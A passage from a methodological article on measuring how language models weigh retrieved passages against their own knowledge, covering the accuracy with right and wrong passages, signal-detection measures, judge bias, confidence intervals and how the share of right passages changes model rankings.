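For Claude Opus, the paper also reports a "context bias" of 15.7%, defined as the probability of a wrong reply when the passage is wrong and the closed-book answer is right. By that definition, the figure should be 41.5% (0.313 + 0.102), or 31.3% if it covers only replies that adopted the passage's answer. The published figure is half of 31.3%, apparently because the denominator also includes the questions with right passages, where this error is impossible. The "prior bias" of 2.1% is likewise half of 4.2%.

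The same problem affects GPT-4o. According to the paper's abstract, models override their own correct knowledge "over 60% of the time", which matches GPT-4o's 0.608, but the table of headline metrics gives GPT-4o's context bias as 0.304. Both rates describe the same replies with different denominators, so anyone quoting such a rate should also state its denominator.

The two accuracies add up to 1.486 for Claude Opus, 1.230 for GPT-4o and 1.001 for Llama-3. A blind choice between the model's memory and the context would give 1. Llama-3 was still somewhat selective, because when it gave one of the two answers, it chose the passage's 95% of the time if the passage was right and 72% if it was wrong. But it often gave neither answer, and those mistakes lower the sum however well it chooses between the sources. The sum is therefore weak support for Wu and colleagues' description of Llama-3 as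 close to random at choosing between the two.

Adding four more documents to the prompt erased Claude Opus's lead over GPT-4o. Claude Opus's accuracy with a right passage fell from 90.1% to 77.8%, while GPT-4o's accuracy with a wrong passage rose from 35.5% to 53.5%. The two accuracies then summed to 1.396 for Claude Opus and 1.403 for GPT-4o. The number of documents in the prompt can therefore change the ranking of models with close scores.

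Some tests of newer models measure only whether they resist misleading context. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports how often models gave the real-world answer when the context pointed to a false one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 49.57% of cases and gave the context's answer in 40.43%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 12.86% and 81.94%. The paper ranks models by a "reality rate" that counts only these two kinds of answer, which raises GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 55.08%. A model that ignored its context could top this ranking. The misleading material also includes worked examples, so the results may not apply to retrieved passages. *RAG-Stress* (2026), a different benchmark from Yang and colleagues' RAGSTRESS, also measures only resistance, by counting how often models switch from a correct answer to a planted false one.

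Yang and colleagues test a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, with both correct and misleading context, but they report figures for all questions together and don't separate out the conflicts.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The sum of the two accuracies measures how selective a model is, but it doesn't show which way the model leans. Signal detection theory provides a measure of each. It describes an observer who says yes whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. Here, saying yes means adopting the passage's answer. *H*, the hit rate, is the share of right passages that the model adopts, and *F*, the false-alarm rate, is the share of wrong passages that it adopts. Then

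*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))*

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The sensitivity *d′* is zero if the model adopts right and wrong passages equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion *c* is negative if the model leans towards accepting passages and positive if it leans towards rejecting them.

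For Claude Opus, *H* is 0.901 and *F* is 0.313:

*d′* = 1.287 − (−0.487) ≈ 1.77

*c* = −½ (1.287 − 0.487) ≈ −0.40

For GPT-4o, *H* is 0.903 and *F* is 0.608:

*d′* = 1.299 − 0.274 ≈ 1.02

*c* = −½ (1.299 + 0.274) ≈ −0.79

GPT-4o was less sensitive than Claude Opus and had a lower threshold for accepting what it read. Raising the threshold alone would not have closed the gap. If GPT-4o's threshold rose until it adopted only 31.3% of wrong passages, as Claude Opus did, the theory predicts that it would adopt only about 70% of right ones.

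| Model | Sum of accuracies | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 1.486 | 1.77 | −0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.317 | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.248 | 1.11 | −0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 1.230 | 1.02 | −0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.078 | 0.68 | −0.66 |
| Llama-3 | 1.001 | 0.74 | −0.44 |

The two measures rank different models last because they count "neither" answers differently. When the passage is wrong, an answer from neither source counts as a failure in the sum because it is usually false, but as successful resistance in *F* because the model did not adopt the passage. Llama-3 gave many such answers, so its *d′* overstates its performance. An evaluator can report the share of "neither" answers next to *d′*, or also calculate *d′* using only replies that match one of the two sources.

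A deeper problem is that *H* and *F*, like the two accuracies, come from different questions, *H* from those the model got wrong closed-book and *F* from those it got right. News makes up about 32% of the questions behind GPT-4o's *H* but under 4% of those behind its *F*, because GPT-4o could answer few news questions from memory. A high *d′* may also reflect firmly stored answers rather than an ability to recognise false passages.

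An evaluator can isolate that ability by using only questions that the model gets wrong closed-book and giving it both passages for each. Both rates then cover the same questions. If the model remembers Juan Soto as a Padre, accepting the Mets counts toward *H* and accepting the White Sox counts toward *F*.

The criterion also depends on the test. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, study when models should use a tool and warn against comparing *c* across benchmarks whose examples differ. With passages, a test full of places like Miameme will produce a lower *F*, and therefore a higher *c*, than one full of places like Fort Lauderdale for the same model. On a single test, *c* is still informative. Dong and colleagues describe two models with nearly the same average accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on cases that did and did not need a tool. One rarely used the tool, even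 when it was needed, and the other used it on most examples, including many that did not need it.

Because *z* is infinite at rates of 0% and 100%, researchers usually apply the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A model that adopts all of 50 right passages then gets an *H* of 0.990 and a *z* of 2.33. With 500 out of 500, *z* is 3.09. Very high values of *d′* therefore partly reflect the number of questions.

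### A test with claims about photographs

*GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies these measures to recent models that check claims about photographs. A model sees a street-level photograph and the name of a place, and must say whether the photograph was taken within 150 metres of that place. A delivery company might use such a check to confirm that a driver has reached the right door. The claim serves as the passage, and the model can test it against the photograph.

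The false claims name places from 150 metres to 6 kilometres away, so the researchers can calculate *d′* for each level of difficulty. Five models gave 6,270 replies about 100 photographs.

| Model | True claims accepted (*H*) | False claims accepted (*F*) | *d′*, nearest false claims | *d′*, farthest | *c*, nearest | *c*, farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 0.68 | 2.36 | −1.14 | −0.31 |
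| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.32 | 1.95 | +0.23 | +1.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.51 | 1.13 | +0.39 | +0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.24 | 1.07 | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 0.22 | 0.82 | −0.68 | −0.37 |

Claude Opus 5 accepted fewer than half of the true claims, the second-lowest share of the five models. A test that used only true claims would rank it near the bottom, but its *d′* was the second-highest at every distance except the shortest. It distinguished true claims from false ones fairly well but needed a lot of evidence to accept a claim.

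Plain accuracy would mislead here too, because it depends on what share of the claims are true. If half were true, Gemini would score about 79% and Claude Opus 5 about 67%. If only one in six were true, Claude Opus 5 would score about 80% and Gemini about 70%, even though Gemini has the higher *d′* at every distance.

No model reached a *d′* of 1 for the nearest false claims, those about places just outside the 150 metres. Like the plausible false update that puts Soto on the White Sox, these claims are hard to rule out from the evidence. An evaluator who averaged them with claims about places 6 kilometres away would get a respectable score that was too high for the near claims and too low for the far ones.

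Zhang and Wang also swapped in photographs from another continent to check that the models were using the image. Four of the models then accepted at most 3.5% of the claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 18.1%, so it was probably relying partly on the name of the place. A similar check for text could replace the passage with one about another subject.

### Errors by the judge

A program can compare short answers with a list of accepted names, but longer replies usually need a human or another language model to grade them. A model acting as judge may rely on its own knowledge instead of the passage. If it has learned that Tami Lynn sang the song, it may be less likely to accept "Anne Archer", even though that answer matches the passage. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies cases where a judge must grade an answer against a reference that contradicts its own knowledge.

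*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The researchers gave nine models sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to write the facts out as sentences. Some sets were true, and others had names or dates swapped. A judge then rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each text reproduced its input, whether or not the input was true.

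Texts based on false facts scored lower than texts based on true ones, by 0.049 points with Kimi K3 as the judge and by 0.177 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Both judges rated the same texts, so the models' behaviour cannot explain why the two gaps differ. DeepSeek's scores alone would have clearly supported the conclusion that models write less faithfully when they don't believe the input.

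The researchers rated texts themselves and compared their ratings with the judges'. On the 540 texts used to refine the judge's instructions, weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.712 for Kimi and 0.555 for DeepSeek. On 108 fresh texts, Kimi stayed at 0.711 and DeepSeek fell to 0.350. DeepSeek's earlier score had come partly from adjusting the instructions to the first set of texts.

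Even Kimi's small difference may not be real. Kimi scored answers 0.35 points higher than the human raters did on true inputs, but only 0.16 points higher on false ones. This gap of 0.19 is almost four times the 0.049 that Kochelka and colleagues set out to explain. They conclude that they cannot cleanly separate the effect from the judge's bias.

If the judge grades answers too leniently only when the passage is right, or only when it is wrong, it will change only one of the two accuracies, which looks like a difference in the model. An overall agreement rate can hide this bias, so evaluators should compare the judge's grades with human grades on a sample, separately for right and wrong passages.

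Reporting a second judge's scores can help. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports separate scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have a correlation of 0.838 over 2,705 replies. This suggests that the two judges rank replies similarly, but judges trained on the same facts could share the same bias. For short answers, a simpler precaution is to have the judge decide only whether two names refer to the same thing, without showing it the question.

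### Intervals and sample size

For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent questions, the 95% interval extends roughly

*1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)*

on either side. At an accuracy of 50%, that is about 10 points with 100 questions, 5 with 400 and 3 with 1,000. ClashEval puts Claude Opus's accuracy with wrong passages at 58.5%, with an interval from 55.0% to 61.9%. Another table in the same paper gives 60.8% for what appears to be the same quantity, so a difference of two points between models would mean little.

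On conflict questions, *n* can be far smaller than the size of the dataset. Suppose a model answers 12% of 500 questions correctly closed-book, the rate for the small models in Setiawan's study. Only 60 questions can then be used to test whether it resists a wrong passage, and if it resists on half of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 13 points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points would require about 385 known questions, or about 3,200 questions in all. For right-passage accuracy, *n* is small when the model already knows nearly every answer, because few questions are left for the passage to correct.

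The formula also assumes that the replies are independent. Replies to ten altered versions of one ClashEval question are not, because a model that assigns high probability to its original answer will tend to resist all ten. Zhang and Wang treat each site as one unit because photographs of the same street show the same buildings. Grouping by site multiplied the standard errors in their statistical tests by between 0.9 and 1.8.

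Bootstrapping can deal with such groups, and it also works for quantities like *d′* that have no simple formula:

1. Draw questions at random with replacement until the new set is as large as the original. Keep all the replies to a question together.
2. Recalculate both accuracies, or *d′* and *c*, on the new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

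To compare two models, or one model under two conditions, the evaluator should recalculate the difference in each round, because this paired method can be much more precise. Suppose one model answers 180 of 300 questions correctly and another answers 165. If the evaluator treats the two results as separate samples, the difference is 5 points with an interval of about 8 either way, so it could easily be chance. But if the models differ on only 35 questions, and the first model is the correct one on 25 of them, the paired interval is about 4 points either way and excludes zero.

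Setiawan used 10,000 paired resamples to compare misleading passages with passages that contained no answer. With the instruction to abstain, Phi-4-mini answered 43.1% of 202 questions when the passage was misleading and 1.0% of the same questions when it contained no answer. The difference of 42.1 points had an interval from 35 to 49, so 202 questions were more than enough to detect an effect of that size.

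When two models know different answers, their conflict questions overlap only partly, so only the shared questions can be paired. The bootstrap should then draw from the full list of questions in each round and pick out each model's own conflict questions from that draw.

A 95% interval does not account for bias in the judge. Kochelka and colleagues' interval for the difference of 0.049 excluded zero, and more texts would have narrowed it without reducing Kimi's leniency towards true inputs.

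## Choosing the share of right passages

Evaluators often want to combine the two accuracies into a single number for ranking models. This requires a weight, the share of right passages, *f*. Test designers can set *f* without meaning to. If a test has one right passage and ten wrong versions for each question, averaging over all the replies makes *f* 1/11, or about 9%.

### A straight line for each model

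Suppose a test has *n* questions and the passage is right for a share *f* of them. A model with right-passage accuracy *R* and wrong-passage accuracy *W* gives *fnR* true answers on the first group and *(1 − f)nW* on the second. Dividing the total by *n* gives the pooled score:

*S(f) = fR + (1 − f)W = W + f(R − W)*

If *R* and *W* don't change with *f*, overall accuracy follows a straight line from *W*, when every passage is wrong, to *R*, when every passage is right. On conflict questions where one source is right, accuracy rises from 0% to 100% for a model that always follows the passage and falls from 100% to 0% for a model that always ignores it.

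Two models tie where their lines cross. If model 1 is better with right passages and model 2 is better with wrong ones, that happens at

*f\* = (W₂ − W₁) / [(R₁ − R₂) + (W₂ − W₁)]*

Model 1 scores higher above this share, and model 2 scores higher below it. If one model is better on both right and misleading passages, the lines don't cross between 0 and 1, and that model scores higher at every share.

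### ClashEval at other shares

In the 2024 results of Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o has accuracies of 0.903 and 0.327 on conflict questions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash has 0.860 and 0.388. They tie at

*f\* = 0.061 / (0.043 + 0.061) ≈ 0.59*

The table pools the published rates at three shares.

| Model | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 61.7% | 74.3% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 48.1% | 65.8% | 83.7% |
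| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 43.5% | 62.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 61.5% | 84.5% |

GPT-4o ranks last of the four models when a tenth or half of the passages are right, and second when nine tenths are. Claude Opus ranks first in all three cases, and GPT-4o would overtake it only if more than 99% of the passages were right. Wu and colleagues warn that they deliberately included many errors, so their figures don't represent error rates in ordinary use.

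The share of right passages at which GPT-4o and Gemini tie is also very uncertain. If we treat the four rates as independent and use their published 95% intervals, it could lie between about 0.28 and 0.84. Within that range, the data don't establish which model is better. The real interval may be narrower because both models answered questions from the same set, but checking this would require the individual replies.

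Small changes in the inputs also matter. Another table in the same paper lists GPT-4o's wrong-passage accuracy as 0.355 instead of 0.327. With that figure, the share of right passages at which GPT-4o and Gemini tie drops from 0.59 to 0.43, and GPT-4o scores slightly higher than Gemini when half the passages are right. When Wu and colleagues gave the models five documents instead of one, the share at which GPT-4o and Claude Opus tie dropped from 0.99 to 0.48.

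### The share among conflicts

These lines cover only questions where exactly one of the two sources is right. So *f* in the formula should be the share of right passages among those questions, which can be very different from the share among all passages.

Let *m* be the model's closed-book accuracy, and suppose that its errors are independent of the passages' errors. The share among conflicts is then

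*f_c = f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + (1 − f)m]*

The table applies this to 1,000 questions, 900 of which come with a right passage.

| Closed-book accuracy | Passage right, memory wrong | Passage wrong, memory right | Share of right passages among these conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

Every row uses the same passages. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly from memory should usually adopt a passage's answer when it contradicts its own, while a model that answers 95% correctly should usually keep its own answer. The right response to a conflict can therefore reverse if developers improve a model's memory without changing its search engine.

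Errors are probably not independent, since both models and websites make more of them on obscure subjects. Suppose the model in the last row is wrong on 50 questions, and 40 of them are among the 100 with a wrong passage. Then 10 conflicts have a right passage and 60 have a wrong one, so the share of right passages falls from 32% to 14%.

Two models in the same deployment can also need different values of *f_c*, because their closed-book accuracy can differ. On ClashEval's questions, GPT-4o's closed-book accuracy was 47%, and Gemini's figures for the six domains average about 25%. If 80% of all passages were right, the share of right passages among conflicts would be 82% for GPT-4o and 92% for Gemini. Comparing their lines at a single *f* shows which model chooses better between its sources, but someone choosing a product needs accuracy over all questions. With right passages, accuracy over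 all questions was 94% for GPT-4o and about 90% for Gemini. With wrong passages, the published rates imply about 15% and 10%, if neither model gives many true answers when both sources are wrong. GPT-4o would then lead at every share, including 0.59, where the two models had tied.

The share of right passages among conflicts can also be measured directly. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) used Google Search to retrieve ten passages for each of 1,000 questions from four datasets. The passages conflicted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's internal knowledge on 19.2% of the questions. They were right in 52.6% of these conflicts and the model in 47.4%, so always trusting either one would have given the wrong answer about half the time. With about 192 conflicts, the 95% interval for the passages' share is roughly 46% to 60%.

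### GRACE

In October 2026, Pham Van and Tran published GRACE, a benchmark for studying the effect of changing *f*. Each question comes with a list of facts from Wikidata, and the researchers change only those facts. For example, one question is which Australian state has Melbourne as its capital. The table shows the four versions of the context, which they call "states", and the scores of several methods that use Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

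| State | The context gives | Plain reader | USC | Astute RAG | GenRead | Their system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Victoria | 70.5 | 71.6 | 40.1 | 1.2 | 64.3 |
| Broken | no answer | 37.3 | 45.9 | 24.6 | 1.0 | 44.1 |
| Wrong branch | Western Australia | −63.9 | −56.9 | −8.4 | −1.5 | 17.9 |
| Competing | both states | 46.5 | 57.2 | 30.4 | −1.5 | 55.0 |

The plain reader is a single prompt that contains the question and the context. USC samples several replies and has the model pick the most consistent one. Astute RAG (Wang et al.) has the model write down what it knows and reconcile that with the retrieved text. GenRead also has the model write its own passage, but answers from that passage instead of the supplied context.

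The scores are the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. An abstention counts as zero, so a system that always answers and is right half the time scores the same as one that never answers. An answer with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points on average, so a system should answer when *q* is above one half and abstain otherwise.

#### Why the best score is convex

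The score of any fixed method, pooled over clean and wrong-branch contexts, is again a straight line in *f*. Pham Van and Tran compare these lines with *S\*(f)*, the best score possible when the method is chosen knowing *f*. They prove that *S\** is convex, so it never rises above a line segment joining two of its points.

The proof compares two shares with the point halfway between them. The score of the method that is best at the halfway point follows a straight line as the share changes, so its score there is the average of its scores at the two ends. Neither of those two scores can exceed *S\**, the best score at that end. The best score at the halfway point is therefore no higher than the average of the best scores at the ends. The same argument works for any other point in between.

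In the simplest case, conflicts contain no clues about which source is right. If exactly one source is right in each conflict and *f* is the share of right passages, always following the passage scores 100 × (2*f* − 1) and always following memory scores 100 × (1 − 2*f*). Someone who knows that 90% of the passages are right can score 80 by following them, and someone who knows that only 10% are right can score 80 by using memory. At one half, both choices score zero. Plotted against *f*, the best score is V-shaped, with the passage the better choice above one half and memory the better choice below it.

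The theorem doesn't show how much a fixed method loses. A method that could always tell right passages from wrong ones would be best at every share without knowing *f*. The loss depends on how well methods make that distinction, which has to be measured.

#### What the methods scored

Pham Van and Tran tested thirteen methods with Llama-3.1-8B and nine of them with Qwen, on 675 questions in all four states. No method was strong on both clean and wrong-branch contexts. With Qwen, USC beat six of the other eight methods on both, so only USC, Astute RAG and GenRead could be best at any share of right passages. By the tie formula, GenRead is best below a share of about 0.15, Astute RAG from there to about 0.61, and USC above that. With Llama, the best method at the tested shares changed as the share rose, from Astute RAG to the plain reader, then to USC, and then to AdaCAD, which amplifies the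 context's influence on the answer.

Their own system first prompts the model six times for short notes from memory. A small network estimates how reliable each note is, and the model then outputs both the information in the context and the information from its memory. Finally, a selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, adjusts the answers that came from the context, and selects the best one if its probability is above one half.

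The adjustment uses a setting, π, for the operator's estimate of *f*. The researchers trained the selector on data in which a quarter of the contexts were clean, so they multiply the odds of a context's answer by

*[π / (1 − π)] / [0.25 / 0.75]*

Suppose the selector gives such an answer a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Setting π to 0.75 multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the probability to 86%. Setting it to 0.1 divides the original odds by three, which lowers the probability to 18%.

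The next table combines Qwen's clean and wrong-branch scores at several shares of right passages. The last row follows from the margins Pham Van and Tran report over the best other method.

| Method | *f* = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | −50.5 | −30.3 | 3.3 | 36.9 | 57.1 |
| USC | −44.1 | −24.8 | 7.4 | 39.5 | 58.8 |
| Astute RAG | −3.6 | 3.7 | 15.9 | 28.0 | 35.3 |
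| GenRead | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Their system, π fixed at 0.25 | 22.5 | 29.5 | 41.1 | 52.7 | 59.7 |
| Their system, π = *f* | 24.5 | 29.5 | 37.2 | 50.9 | 62.3 |

With π set to the true share of right passages, the system beats every other method in the table, by 25.7 points when that share is 0.1 and by 3.5 when it is 0.9. At 0.99 it leads by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. The margins are smaller with Llama, at 10.7 points for a share of 0.1 and 4.4 for 0.5, and there is no statistically clear lead from 0.75 upwards.

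The two bottom rows complicate the paper's argument that conflicts need a prior. With π fixed at 0.25, the system is itself a fixed rule with a straight line, yet it beats every other method until about 91% of the contexts are right. At shares of 0.5 and 0.75, it does better with π fixed than with π set to the true share. At a share of 0.5, Llama also does better with π fixed, scoring 26.8 compared with 22.7 when π matches the share. One possible cause is that π is defined only over contexts that give an answer. Broken contexts give none, so at least a third of the remaining contexts in the four-state mix were right. If the training data corresponded to a π above 0.25, the formula would shift too far towards the context.

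Most of the advantage seems to come from the notes. Without them, the system's overall score with Qwen fell from 45.3 to 23.6, barely above the plain reader's 22.6.

GRACE also favours this system, because the same researchers built both and trained the selector on other questions from the same generator. The false answer was "George Washington" in 101 of the 675 wrong-branch contexts, a pattern that a trained component could learn, although removing those records hardly changed the results. An earlier selector benefited from a loose matching rule by listing several names in one answer. Pham Van and Tran tightened the rule, which cut that selector's score from 48.9 to 19.2. They describe their GRACE results as an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere.

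### The same system on ClashEval

For a fairer test, Pham Van and Tran froze the system, wrote down their hypotheses and ran it once on ClashEval. Of the 10,942 documents, 89% were altered, so *f* was 0.114 over all questions. The table shows the results with Llama.

| Method | All documents | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRead | −9.5 | −9.1 | −9.5 |
| Their system, π = 0.25 | −29.1 | 44.8 | −38.6 |
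| Astute RAG | −32.8 | 48.9 | −43.3 |
| Plain reader | −40.2 | 75.3 | −55.0 |

GenRead ranked first because it ignored the documents and abstained on 62% of the questions. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and beaten all four systems. On unaltered documents, GenRead trailed the researchers' system by 53.9 points.

The tie formula shows that the overall column is a weak guide to which method is best. The researchers' system ties with both GenRead and the plain reader when the share of right passages is about 0.35. Below that share GenRead is best, and above it the plain reader beats the system, so the system never has a clear lead at this setting. With π at 0.1, the system leads both only when the share is between about 0.33 and 0.39. The system did better with Qwen, tying with Astute RAG on the full set and beating it whenever at least a quarter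 of the documents were unaltered.

Pham Van and Tran found two causes for the weak result with Llama. The system cut off some of the plain reader's answers, keeping the name of a drug but losing the dose. The selector was also overconfident on ClashEval's prose. It gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. Setting π to the true share reduced its calibration error only from 0.35 to 0.31, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 on GRACE.

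On 1,000 questions about housing law, the system scored 2.0 against the plain reader's 11.4 because Qwen's closed-book answers were wrong 60% of the time. Increasing π to 0.99 raised the system's score to 8.8.

### When more than the share changes

The straight lines and the adjustment for π rest on an assumption called label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, explain it with a program that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. During an outbreak, more patients have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray, so the program's error rates among sick patients and among healthy patients don't change.

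For passages, label shift means that right passages are similar across deployments, and so are wrong ones. *R* and *W* measured in one deployment then apply in another. GRACE satisfies this exactly because every mixture reuses the same clean and wrong-branch contexts. The straight lines on GRACE therefore follow from arithmetic and are not evidence that real deployments behave this way.

Wrong passages vary a great deal in how often they mislead a model, as Amirshahi and colleagues found with GPT-4.1 and health pages. Real errors may also differ from the usual test material. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts examine Google results for 458 queries. The experts found conflicts due to outdated information for 62 queries and due to misinformation for only 5. These are not natural rates, because the researchers chose queries likely to produce conflicts.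 Still, they suggest that a *W* measured on invented falsehoods may be a poor estimate for a deployment where most wrong passages are outdated.

The prompt can also change *W*. In *RAG-Stress*, models consistently gave up more of their correct answers when told to prioritize the documents than when allowed to use prior knowledge. Two companies with the same model and the same share of right passages but different prompts could therefore be on different lines.

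The straight line describes a mix of questions, some with right passages and some with wrong ones. It may not hold when the mix changes within a single prompt that contains several passages. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) counts how many opposing documents it takes to flip a model's yes/no answer. With one or two documents, only distinct evidence changed the model's answer, but as the context grew, paraphrases of the same evidence gained influence faster. Going from one wrong passage in ten to two could therefore have no effect, while going from four to five could flip the answer.

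Even within one deployment, a single *f* can hide differences between subjects. On GRACE questions about subjects such as company owners and chief executives, the researchers' system with Qwen scored 16.1 points below the plain reader on clean contexts. These facts change, and the system sometimes answered from outdated memory instead of using a current record. Measuring *R*, *W* and *f* separately for changing and stable facts would reveal such differences.

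### When one error costs more

The pooled score treats a missed correction and an accepted falsehood as equally bad. If the first costs *a* and the second costs *b*, the expected cost per question is

*fa(1 − R) + (1 − f)b(1 − W)*

This ranks models exactly as the pooled score does at an adjusted share of

*f′ = fa / [fa + (1 − f)b]*

Suppose 90% of the passages in conflicts are right and being misled is five times as bad as missing a correction. The adjusted share is then 0.64. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tie at 0.59, so GPT-4o is still the better choice. If being misled is ten times as bad, the adjusted share is 0.47 and Gemini is better. The choice changes when being misled is more than about 6.3 times as bad.

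Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, describes this way of combining class shares and costs into a single unknown. He plots each classifier's expected cost as a straight line. In his example with credit applications, a one-question rule and a full decision tree tie at about 0.45. He acknowledges that the method doesn't cover changes within a class, which is the label-shift problem again. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) draws such lines for the possible cut-offs of a diagnostic score and traces the lowest line at each cost. Because lower is better, this curve bends the opposite way from *S\**.

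When a system can abstain, the scoring must also set a penalty for wrong answers. Correct-minus-wrong scoring subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If the penalty is *k* times the reward for a right answer, a system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for *k* = 1 and 90% for *k* = 9.

Raising the threshold works only if the system's probabilities reflect how likely it is to be right. On ClashEval with Qwen, Pham Van and Tran looked for a threshold that kept errors to at most 5% of the answers given. Under that limit, the system could answer 93% of the questions when no documents were altered, but only 16% when 10% of them were. They advise against using the system where wrong answers do serious harm and must be rare.

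### Estimating the share in use

An evaluator can estimate *f* most directly by drawing real questions at random, keeping the passages the search returned, and having people check whether each passage's answer is true. If about 90% are right, checking 400 passages gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±3 percentage points. Estimating the share of right passages among conflicts takes more work, because the evaluator also needs the model's closed-book answers. If 19.2% of questions produce a conflict, as in Wang and colleagues' sample, finding 400 conflicts takes about 2,100 questions.

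Some published figures are easy to mistake for estimates of *f*. About 70% of the passages that Wang and colleagues retrieved did not directly contain the true answer, but a passage can lack the answer without giving a false one. Yuan and colleagues counted contradictions among web paragraphs, but we can't tell from that count how many of the paragraphs were right.

An automated judge makes checking cheaper, provided the evaluator corrects for its mistakes. Oumi, which audited Google's AI Overviews in late 2025 and early 2026, had GPT-5 grade the answers and combined the grades with a hand-checked accuracy rate for the judge. That audit graded answers, but the same approach works for passages. Suppose a judge accepts a share *h* of right passages and a share *e* of wrong ones. If it accepts a share *q* of the passages in live use, then

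*f = (q − e) / (h − e)*

For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of right passages and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 84% of passages in live use, the estimate of *f* is (0.84 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 90%. This is the two-class version of the estimator that Lipton and colleagues propose. It needs no labels from live use, but the judge has to accept right and wrong passages at different rates. The closer those rates are, the more any sampling error affects the estimate.

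The judge must also make mistakes at the same rates in live use as on the labelled sample. If the evaluator measured the 30% on crude fabrications, but the judge accepts 60% of the outdated pages that users encounter, the true *f* is 80%. Checking a sample from live use by hand is the best protection against this. Lipton and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, the share has changed if and only if the distribution of the judge's verdicts has changed. A sudden drop in the acceptance rate is therefore a good reason to check more passages by hand.

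Pham Van and Tran leave estimating π, the share of right passages, from unlabelled traffic to future work. They suggest setting it to 0.25 for unverified contexts, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones, and 0.9 or more for curated ones. These are rough settings for one system, and "mostly reliable" would normally mean a share well above 0.5.

Telling the model what share of passages is right may not make it weigh them correctly, even if the estimate is good. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models follow cues about how recent a source is more consistently than explicit information about its reliability. An operator who adds "90% of these passages are right" to the prompt needs to measure both accuracies again, because the model may ignore the sentence or overreact to it.

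### Reporting both accuracies

Readers cannot recover the two accuracies from a pooled score alone. When half the passages are right, Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 62.4% on ClashEval's conflict questions, but so would a model that answered correctly 62.4% of the time with either kind of passage. If 90% of the passages were right, Gemini would score 81.3% and the other model would still score 62.4%. A reader who has both accuracies, the questions they cover and the test's own *f* can recalculate the score for any other share of right passages or weighting of errors.

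*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* makes a similar argument about classifiers in general. It keeps the two error rates separate from assumptions about how common each class is and how much each kind of error matters, and calls one classifier better outright only if it is better under all such assumptions. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), which introduces a training method called TRACE, reports its results in a way that allows this check. With right passages, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 6.0 and 15.8 points higher after TRACE than after Knowledgeable-R1 training, depending on the type of question. With wrong passages, the margin varied with the model and the type of question, so a reader who expects many wrong passages will need the figures for the model and question type closest to their own.

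## Drawing and reading the trade-off curve

An evaluator can plot the two accuracies, with right-passage accuracy *R* on the horizontal axis and wrong-passage accuracy *W* on the vertical axis. Each point represents one model at one setting. On conflict questions where exactly one source is right, a model that always follows the passage is at (1, 0), and one that always ignores it is at (0, 1). A model that chooses between the sources without regard to which is right falls on the straight line between those points. A model that always chooses the right source is at (1, 1). If the plot covers all questions instead, the always-ignore point moves to (*m*, *m*), where *m* is the model's closed-book accuracy.

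Two models at different points may differ only in how readily they follow the text they are given. A trade-off curve shows whether changing one setting would move the first model's point onto the second's. If it would, an operator could quickly remove the difference.

### How to draw it

1. Fix the list of conflict questions with one closed-book test before touching the control. Otherwise each setting may end up with its own set of questions.
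2. Choose a control and try it on separate questions to find settings that spread the points out.
3. Freeze five to ten settings, including the default.
4. Run every setting on both the right and the wrong passages of the test set, and save the replies.
5. Plot the points and join neighbouring settings with straight lines.
6. Bootstrap the questions to get intervals, keeping all replies to a question together across settings.

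Each point needs an uncertainty interval on each axis. The points on one curve come from the same questions, so their errors tend to be correlated, and the curve's shape is usually more certain than its height.

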